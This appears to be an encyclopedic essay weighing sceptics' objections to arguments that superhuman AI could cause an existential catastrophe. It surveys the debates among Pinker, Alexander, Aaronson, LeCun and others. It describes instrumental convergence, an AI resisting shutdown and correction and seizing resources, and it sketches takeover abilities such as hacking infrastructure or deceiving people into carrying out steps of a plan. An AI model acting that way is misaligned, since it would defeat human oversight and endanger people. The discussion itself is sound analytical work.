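# Can superhuman AI be aligned with human values? The sceptics' objections and the replies to them

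## The argument that sceptics reject, and the kinds of sceptic

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists have warned that people may build machines more intelligent than themselves and then fail to control them. Others think the warning is confused, premature or wrong about how machines work. For decades, only a small group of computer scientists and philosophers argued about this. The dispute reached the wider public in the 2020s, when the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies said they aimed to build systems that can do anything a person can do.

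Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, also called superhuman AI, as a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The chess program Stockfish is neither, because it beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, such as a world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important.

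Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want, including in situations that its training did not cover. *The Problem*, a 2025 case for alarm by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides this task in two. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it as far as it can. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. A training algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and developers cannot tell from good scores what the system is aiming at.

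People worried about superhuman AI long before anyone could build it. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Most AI researchers remained unconvinced, and in 2009 a panel of the main American AI society reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument the form that most later writers attack or defend, and in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that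 the technology they were building might kill everyone. Within weeks the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander were debating the matter in public, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026).

### The argument in four premises

Proponents, meaning those who hold that the argument is strong enough to act on, state it in many ways. Most versions reduce to this:

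1. Possibility: superintelligence is a coherent idea and a possible thing.
2. Timing: people may build it within decades or sooner.
3. Goals: it may have goals that conflict with ours, and no reliable method yet prevents this.
4. Power: it could act on those goals with irreversible effect.

The conclusion is that the risk deserves serious effort now.

MIRI argues that superhuman AI is possible because nothing suggests that human ability is an upper limit. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The human birth canal limits the size of the brain, while an AI developer who wants ten times the computing power can connect ten times as many chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. This shows that a machine can move quickly through the range of human ability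 in one domain, but Go is a closed game with a clear winner, and the same may not hold for science or politics. In 2025, MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades.

The argument that goals lead to danger does not assume that the system has malice or feelings. MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world towards a particular outcome and finds ways round obstacles. Developers want this trait because long, complicated tasks require it. But a person who tries to switch the system off, or to give it a different goal, is also an obstacle. A system that pursues almost any goal therefore has a reason to keep running, resist correction and gather resources. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.

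AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* makes a stronger claim than the premise above, which is only that conflicting goals *may* arise. It argues that if people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems prefer will *probably* be as bad as extinction, because nobody can write down the goals of any human being and small departures from human goals soon grow into intense conflict.

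To estimate the risk, we can replace every "may" and "could" in the premises with "will", and give each premise a probability on the condition that the earlier ones hold. If each of the four has a probability of one half, the chance that all of them hold is about 6 per cent, which is ample reason for serious effort when the loss is permanent. At one fifth each, the chance is about 1 in 600, and reasonable people could differ over how much effort that warrants. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of contingencies, any one of which could fail. His reasoning is arithmetically sound, and it is a strong objection to any claim of near-certainty. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act, and four premises can yield that figure only if their probabilities average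 more than 97 per cent. The objection is much weaker against the modest conclusion that the risk deserves serious effort.

So the possibility, timing and power premises and the first half of the goals premise need only be plausible when taken together. The second half of the goals premise, a claim about the present state of engineering, has to be true, because if a reliable method of alignment already existed, the remaining task would be to apply it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption, not included in the four premises, that work done now can reduce the risk.

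*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the popular argument that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, outweighs doubt. This argument fails because the same multiplication would justify unlimited spending on any imaginable disaster, so it gives no reason to single out superintelligence. Proponents need a probability that is high enough to take seriously in its own right.

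### Sceptics by the premise they deny

From here on, "sceptic" means someone who rejects or strongly doubts at least one of the four premises. Sorting sceptics by the premises they dispute shows what evidence would change their minds.

Pinker rejects the premise that a general superintelligence is possible. In remarks quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), Pinker called the idea incoherent and likened it to Superman's powers, which people can imagine although nothing physical could have them. On this view, real intelligence is a set of algorithms for solving particular problems in particular worlds, and machines will probably always exceed people at some tasks and not at others. If Pinker is right, the argument's remaining premises concern something that cannot exist.

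Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, mainly disputes the argument's claim about timing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a reply to the Anthropic employees, Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still needed. Someone can find superintelligence plausible without knowing whether it is possible, so Newport's case rests mainly on those missing innovations and how long they will take. Newport does expect nearer-term harms from the race to build superintelligence, namely reckless experiments and "cyber mayhem".

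The best-known opponent of the goals premise is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs the company AMI Labs. He accepts that superhuman AI is possible, and in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains. He denies that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead there. He doesn't fear superintelligence because he thinks machines will lack the motive to dominate. He told a conference in India in February 2026 that people seek domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want it only "if we hardwire it into them", as ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports. He added that of course nobody will build machines that way.

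Proponents have two answers to this. First, instrumental convergence, if it holds, gives an AI a motive to seize resources that does not depend on wanting prestige and that nobody needs to build in. Second, somebody might build in a harmful aim on purpose, which Yampolskiy considers the strongest single argument against scepticism. That possibility refutes the assurance that nobody will build in such an aim, but it does not show that alignment is hard, since a machine that does what a murderous designer wants is aligned with that designer.

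Richard Hanania, a political commentator, doubts the power premise. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he argues from diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that past some level, being cleverer may add little to what an agent can do. A superintelligence with hostile goals would then be a nuisance or an ordinary enemy, and people could recover from its attacks.

Another group of critics need not deny any premise of the argument but disputes the order of priorities. The journalist Jonathan Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, expects that a superintelligence, if anyone can engineer one, would care about people as little as people care about ants, but gives priority to the damage that the super-rich are already doing, with AI as their newest tool. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports that Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher,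 considers the distant future too uncertain for useful study and also prefers to work on immediate, well-defined problems. These critics are not sceptics in the strict sense. They disagree with proponents about where attention and money should go, and evidence about what AI can do will not settle that disagreement.

Many sceptics deny a premise only in part. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism that accepts how fast AI has improved and sees no barrier in principle to machines doing whatever human minds do. These sceptics, who Williams says include Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, expect slower self-improvement, patchier and weaker superintelligence, and more gradual social change than proponents predict. Williams is broadly sympathetic, but he finds no conclusive argument on that side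 and concludes that such sceptics must allow that the proponents might be right. That is a large concession, because a sceptic who makes it, while doubting that superintelligence is imminent, may still find all four premises plausible enough for the modest conclusion.

### Other ways of sorting the objections

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published what he describes as the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. He lists 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. He also distinguishes the sceptic, who doubts the danger from future superintelligent systems, from the "denier", who rejects concern even about systems already in use. A third kind, the "AI safety skeptic", accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make AI safe.

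The headings group objections by subject, so objections under one heading can target different premises. The technical group includes the claims that superintelligence is impossible (against possibility), that drives such as self-preservation must be programmed in (against goals) and that people can always turn a machine off (against power). The list also includes "AI Can't be Safe", which implies a greater danger but counts as an objection because it contradicts the unstated assumption that work done now can help.

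In his paper, Yampolskiy openly criticises the sceptics. He compares them to people who deny climate change, attributes their views to ignorance, bias and conflicts of interest, and proposes education as the cure. He answers most objections in a few sentences. He is also inconsistent about expert opinion. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus on AI risk, but when sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that truth is not decided by vote. The longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy goes further. It assumes from the start that the objections fail, sorting them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion".

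Both surveys are still useful as catalogues, and the later one quotes some objections directly. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for instance, compared safety research without an understanding of AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the field has produced many publications, but this does not address Littman's doubt about whether the work will fit the machines that are eventually built.

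*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online outline whose writer says they are not an expert, comes much closer to sorting the objections by premise. It has five groups, each with an invented name.

| Position | Group in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* | An example from Yampolskiy, with its heading |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | Fizzlers | "Superintelligence is Impossible" (technical) |
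| It is very far off | Fizzlers, subgroup "When-skeptics" | "Too Far" (priorities) |
| It would not want to harm us | Why-skeptics | "Superintelligence is Benevolence" (ethical) |
| A method of alignment will arrive in time | Solvabilists | "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" (miscellaneous) |
| It could not overpower us | How-skeptics | "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" (technical) |
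| Its victory would be a good thing | Anthropociders | "Let the Smarter Beings Win" (ethical) |
| Other harms matter more | No group | "Something Else is More Important" (priorities) |

The outline includes two positions that a list of premises can hide. Solvabilists grant that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals and that nobody can yet prevent it, but they expect a solution in time, perhaps because AI systems will do the alignment research. Anthropociders may accept every premise but deny that the result would be bad, either because they value the AI's existence more than humanity's or because they think the world would be better off without people. The outline omits those who give priority to other harms, because it includes only positions that would remove the worry altogether.

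It also gathers a few poll results, which suggest that published sceptics are a poor guide to what doubters in general think. Among respondents to a British poll who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1 per cent, 61 per cent expected something else to destroy civilisation first, 35 per cent said that AI would not want to defeat humanity, and 34 per cent said that it would be unable to. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so some respondents gave more than one reason, and such reasons can reinforce one another. A person who thinks superintelligence somewhat distant, alignment somewhat tractable and human defences somewhat strong may estimate the risk as very low without firmly denying any premise.

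## What "superintelligence" means and whether intelligence comes in amounts

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, so that one mind can have far more of it than another. Steven Pinker thinks this is a basic mistake. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he accused people who fear AI of treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem.

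The objection returned in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Scott Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in a public letter instead. Alexander replied on 6 October, and on 23 November Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

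In the passage on intelligence that Alexander quotes from the first letter, Pinker complains that proponents treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and then perfect omniscience. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) objects to Alexander by asking "Smarter at what?" and gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism.

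### Pinker's case that intelligence is a mechanism

Pinker had explained his reasoning more fully in June 2022, in a debate with the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, the same basketball strategy can be clever or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose, or whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring "just better and better gadgets". In his view, someone who wants the best possible autonomous driver has no reason to care whether it could also babysit well.

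This conclusion does not follow from the definition. Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented, pointed out that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces strategies. A single player can work out how to play under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and look after a child. An agent that attains many goals in many environments is general in the ordinary sense, and some agents are more general than others. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, another commenter, suggested as a practical threshold a system that could be an above-average worker in 80 per cent of professions. Barak also noted that the same models were already good at both computer code and ordinary text, which counts against the prediction that engineers would build a separate gadget for each job.

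A month later Pinker clarified what he meant by calling superintelligence incoherent. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson records that Pinker accepted that people can define the word and might even recognise the thing if they saw it, but said the same is true of a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build. Aaronson replied that Pinker was now making a claim about engineering, since a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out. Aaronson knew of no physical law against a mind that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann as far as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

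Pinker answered that superintelligence is only a bundle of abilities that people have imagined together, not a single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson then pictured a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told about the digital computer and asks why one device should play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations. Each of these was hard to achieve, as the sceptic would have thought, but one device could do them all because they all turned out to be forms of computation. The comparison shows that inspecting the concept of superintelligence cannot settle whether the abilities of a great scientist, a novelist and a general have a common basis, though it does not prove that they do.

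### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he criticises Bostrom's book for plotting minds on one rising scale, from a small animal to a genius, as if intelligence were loudness in decibels. Such a scale makes it easy to imagine intelligence rising past the human level. Kelly thinks that a mind is a mixture of many abilities and that different species have different mixtures. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where they buried thousands of nuts. In the full essay, on his site The Technium, Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

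Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that one mind can't be more capable than another overall. Suppose we score two minds on ten abilities and one scores higher on all ten. That mind is more capable however we weight the abilities, and we don't have to combine the scores into one number. The comparison becomes unclear only when each mind scores higher on some abilities. Bostrom's definition avoids most of this difficulty by requiring a large lead in virtually all cognitive tasks. MIRI's is stricter and requires superiority "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones".

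Kelly also argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so one general-purpose mind cannot match specialised systems at each of their tasks. This is more plausible, but a general AI system could lose to Stockfish at chess, and to some other specialised program at every other task, and still beat every human at all of them.

### Alexander's reply and the evidence for a general factor

Alexander's main answer to Pinker tries to avoid theories of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model in this series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress must level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

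Pinker's predictions about language models help Alexander's case. By 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and by Alexander's account GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. Pinker had also said in advance that success of this kind would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, so the result does not refute his view of what intelligence is. But if abilities were unrelated gadgets, it would be surprising for successive versions of one kind of model to improve at so many of them together.

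People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists have studied for more than a century. A single statistical factor, called *g*, commonly accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences among people. So the writer Sarah Constantin asked, in a question Aaronson passed on, why some mind could not have more of it than any person has ever had.

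Pinker answered that *g* is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with stronger engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating does not explain how an engine works, and nobody can build a supercar by extrapolating it. Pinker added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. The example is strong because digit recall is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a simple program. Hanania suggested to Pinker that long public arguments over *g* may have led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for all species and machines.

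Alexander replies that the pattern does extend to other species and to machines. Animal studies support the claim about other species, though less strongly than Alexander implies. Louis Matzel and colleagues, in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found one factor that accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared species instead of individuals in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011). They counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food, and deception. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each species had been studied. A score combining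 all five kinds rose with brain volume.

Alexander also cites a 2014 paper by Evan MacLean and colleagues, *The Evolution of Self-Control*, as confirming a general factor. The study tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two self-control tasks. In one, an animal had to reach round the side of a transparent cylinder for food instead of grabbing straight at it. Species with larger brains did better, which supports a link between brain size and self-control. But two tests of self-control cannot show whether memory, tool use and social learning are correlated, so the study leaves open whether there is a general factor.

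Alexander's claim about AI is that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Several studies have tested something similar with standard benchmarks:

- David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively and yielded a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on it, with diminishing returns.
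- Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that one component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores among publicly available models, and that three components accounted for about 97 per cent.
- Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that ability in these models is not a single thing. Three factors described it better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

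These results contradict the view that each ability improves separately, but they are less useful for predicting superintelligence. Many of the models are close relatives trained on similar data, and a developer who spends more on a model raises most of its scores, so the factor may partly measure the size of the budget. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired expertise. The tests are also mostly short written questions, which are weak evidence of the ability to run a laboratory or a year-long project. Finally, the correlations compare models with one another, so they give us reason to expect that the best model at mathematics is also among the best at persuasion, but not that a model that beats all people at mathematics will beat all people at persuasion.

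### A formula for intelligence and the no-free-lunch theorem

In 2022 Pinker wrote that no logician had ever set out an ideal model of general intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had done something very close to that in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected many informal definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is nearly Pinker's own definition, with the range of environments added. They then turned it into a formula:

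Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all such environments that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
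- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit environment about 1 in a million, so simple environments count for much more.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards everywhere.

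The formula defines "more intelligent" precisely, without reference to humans or IQ tests. An agent that can do only one thing scores low because it collects little reward in most environments. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score.

The formula is nearly useless for measuring intelligence, though. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, and for the same reason nobody can build AIXI. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), showed that a bad choice of language can make even AIXI behave terribly, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Legg and Hutter's work therefore refutes the claim that nobody can define general intelligence, but it does not provide an objective scale for comparing a person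 with a machine.

A theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready seems to contradict the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), they proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first prize turns up in the first box in four arrangements, in the second box in two and in the third box in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prize. No strategy can improve on this, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. Nick Nolan, a commenter on Aaronson's second post, cited the AI researcher François Chollet and drew the sceptical conclusion that problem-solving ability makes sense only with respect to a specific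 problem.

But the theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all of those problems are as patternless as the boxes. In the real world, objects keep their shape, similar causes have similar effects, and what worked yesterday often works today. An agent that exploits such regularities will do better on real problems than one that doesn't, and will do worse only in chaotic worlds that nobody inhabits. Legg and Hutter make the same assumption when they give simple environments more weight. If the theorem ruled out general ability in practice, it would also rule it out in human beings, who evolved as foragers but learned to do calculus and fly aeroplanes.

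The theorem does rule out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, which supports Pinker against anyone who expects omniscience. But proponents need only a system that is better than people in the real world.

### Four test cases

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. These categories help when the meaning of "smarter" is unclear.

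The chess engine Stockfish fits Pinker's account and can't be placed sensibly on a single scale of intelligence. But it isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so it is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't undermine the argument.

A company with 100,000 employees can design an airliner, which no individual could do. It is much less impressive at work that can't be divided into parts. A committee of average chess players, for example, will still lose to a grandmaster. Bostrom sets the bar for collective superintelligence well above existing organisations. His definition also has a gap, because it compares a system with the best humans, while the opponents of a hostile AI would be companies, armies and governments. A machine could surpass every individual at every task and still be weaker than the organisations it faced.

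Aaronson offered a human mind run a thousand times faster as proof that at least one possible thing would deserve the name "superintelligence". In his example, a simulation of Einstein's brain, given the physics of 1904 and run at that speed, would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such simulations working together, including copies of von Neumann and Jane Austen, would soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

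Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many fields, and that his proposal to save humanity through world government would be no wiser if he had produced it in seconds. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each additional element doubles the number of candidates, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. He added that faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials.

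Aaronson replied to the point about search that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and would also think faster. This seems right, but Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. If a research programme spends 90 per cent of its time on thought and 10 per cent on waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole programme only about ten times faster. If waiting takes half the time, the programme becomes only about twice as fast. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that the gain could still be large where the evidence is already available. He reckoned that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed in 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it.

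The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected atoms and evolution would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that we can know how much more a faster Einstein would have achieved. The example of the mediocre scientist shows that speed and quality are separate dimensions, as Bostrom's categories imply. A fast mind could still be dangerous, because anyone competing with it over a few hours, for instance to defend a computer network, would face an opponent with the equivalent of months to think.

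Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Language models have often combined such feats with failures at tasks that most people find easy. A model like this is superhuman in one field but falls short of Bostrom's definition. Whether it is "smarter than a human" has no useful answer unless we ask, as Pinker does, "at what?" Superhuman skill at writing proofs threatens nobody's life, but superhuman skill at finding weaknesses in the software that runs power stations could.

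### Superiority in the abilities that matter

The risk argument therefore does not require a single scale of intelligence, or even a system that meets Bostrom's definition. In a deliberately silly example from Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter on the 2022 debate, an AI that sets out to destroy humanity with self-replicating machines does not need to write good novels or understand politics. The risk depends on whether a system surpasses organised groups of people in the abilities that would let it gain and keep control. Those probably include long-range planning, scientific and technical research, hacking, and persuasion.

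Pinker's point about observation is also much weaker when the question is whether a machine could be more intelligent than people. People, too, learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A machine that learns more than they do from the same evidence, or gathers evidence faster, has an advantage over them even if it doesn't know everything.

Proponents who abandon the single scale can no longer simply argue that a machine will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, or assume that a machine that outdoes every mathematician will also outwit every general. They have to say which abilities a takeover would require and show that one system, or several working together, could have them all at once. The studies of benchmark scores indicate that this combination is more likely than Kelly's account suggests, but they do not guarantee it.

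Uneven ability could protect people in some cases. Suppose a plan has five necessary stages, and a system is excellent at four but very bad at the fifth. The plan will fail unless the system can hire people to do the fifth stage, deceive them into doing it, or find a plan that avoids it. A sceptic can accept the rest of this part of the argument and still predict that such gaps will persist. That prediction depends on what engineers manage to build, so future models could prove it wrong.

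## Whether machines can surpass human ability

Some critics argue that logic, mathematics or the nature of the mind makes it impossible to build a machine that surpasses people in every area. If any of them is right, the possibility premise is false. Each of their arguments depends on one step that is much weaker than the others, so the arguments are easiest to judge when set out as numbered premises.

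### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a machine could follow. Take any such system F that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), concluded that minds are not machines:

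1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical truths that the mathematician can establish.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, and the mind is not a machine.

The third premise is the weakest, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. A mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, G is true, but F can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F would be a complete, presumably enormous description of that mathematician's own reasoning. Experts have misjudged the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

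Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their slips, so F need only describe the conclusions they regard as beyond doubt. But feeling certain of each conclusion does not establish that all of them together are consistent. Even a sound version of the argument would show only that people can do one thing that machines can't, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such an exception.

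### Brains as systems that nobody can model

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), start from the physics of the brain:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can run only mathematical models.
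4. A machine could equal human intelligence only by running a model of the system that produces it.
5. So no machine can equal human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one whose parts keep changing how they interact and which never settles into a stable statistical pattern, so records of its past are a poor guide to its future. Conversation is an example, because any remark can change what the speakers are trying to do.

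The second premise is plausible if it concerns exact prediction. Nobody will ever calculate what a particular person will say a week from now. The fourth premise, which Landgrebe and Smith need to get from brains to machines, is the weak one. Intelligence requires competent behaviour, and a machine can behave competently without behaving as any particular brain would. Meteorologists cannot say on which day next year a storm will reach Lisbon, but their programs can generate realistic storms. Similarly, a chatbot has to give a sensible answer, but not necessarily the one a particular person would give. Evolution produced intelligent brains without a mathematical model of them, and engineers do not need one to train a neural network.

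Landgrebe and Smith also predict more specifically that machines will not master human language, because no collection of past conversations covers the next one. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested a modest version of this prediction in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The prediction could still hold for longer and more consequential exchanges, since a year of negotiation is much harder than five minutes of small talk. But that limit would be a matter of degree, which experiments can measure, whereas a mathematical impossibility should have ruled out even this result.

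### The intractability of learning from human data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking may be a form of computation and that a human-like machine is possible in principle. They argue that making one by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Their argument depends on a result that they call the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia:

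1. Making human-like AI by machine learning means solving Ingenia's learning problem.
2. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So nobody can make human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Ingenia works in ideal conditions. The data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and something that a person might do in it, without noise, errors or bias. Ingenia can draw further pairs at will and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find, with some reasonable probability, a program A no longer than a fixed limit K that satisfies

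Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- A(s) is what the program does in situation s.
- B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- n is the number of bits that it takes to describe a situation.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

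This standard is very low. If 10 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation are human-like, a program that acts at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia needs to do only slightly better.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so almost all specialists believe it has no fast solution. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If any of the programs beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Otherwise, it almost certainly would not. This would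 solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if the specialists are right, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified the error in a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He explains that the first two premises concern different problems. In the first, the data come from human behaviour. The second holds only for a method that can learn from *any* data that an efficient program could generate, since the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance might come from anywhere. Human behaviour has patterns that a learner can exploit, such as chess players making legal moves. A method could therefore succeed on human data and fail on the strings.

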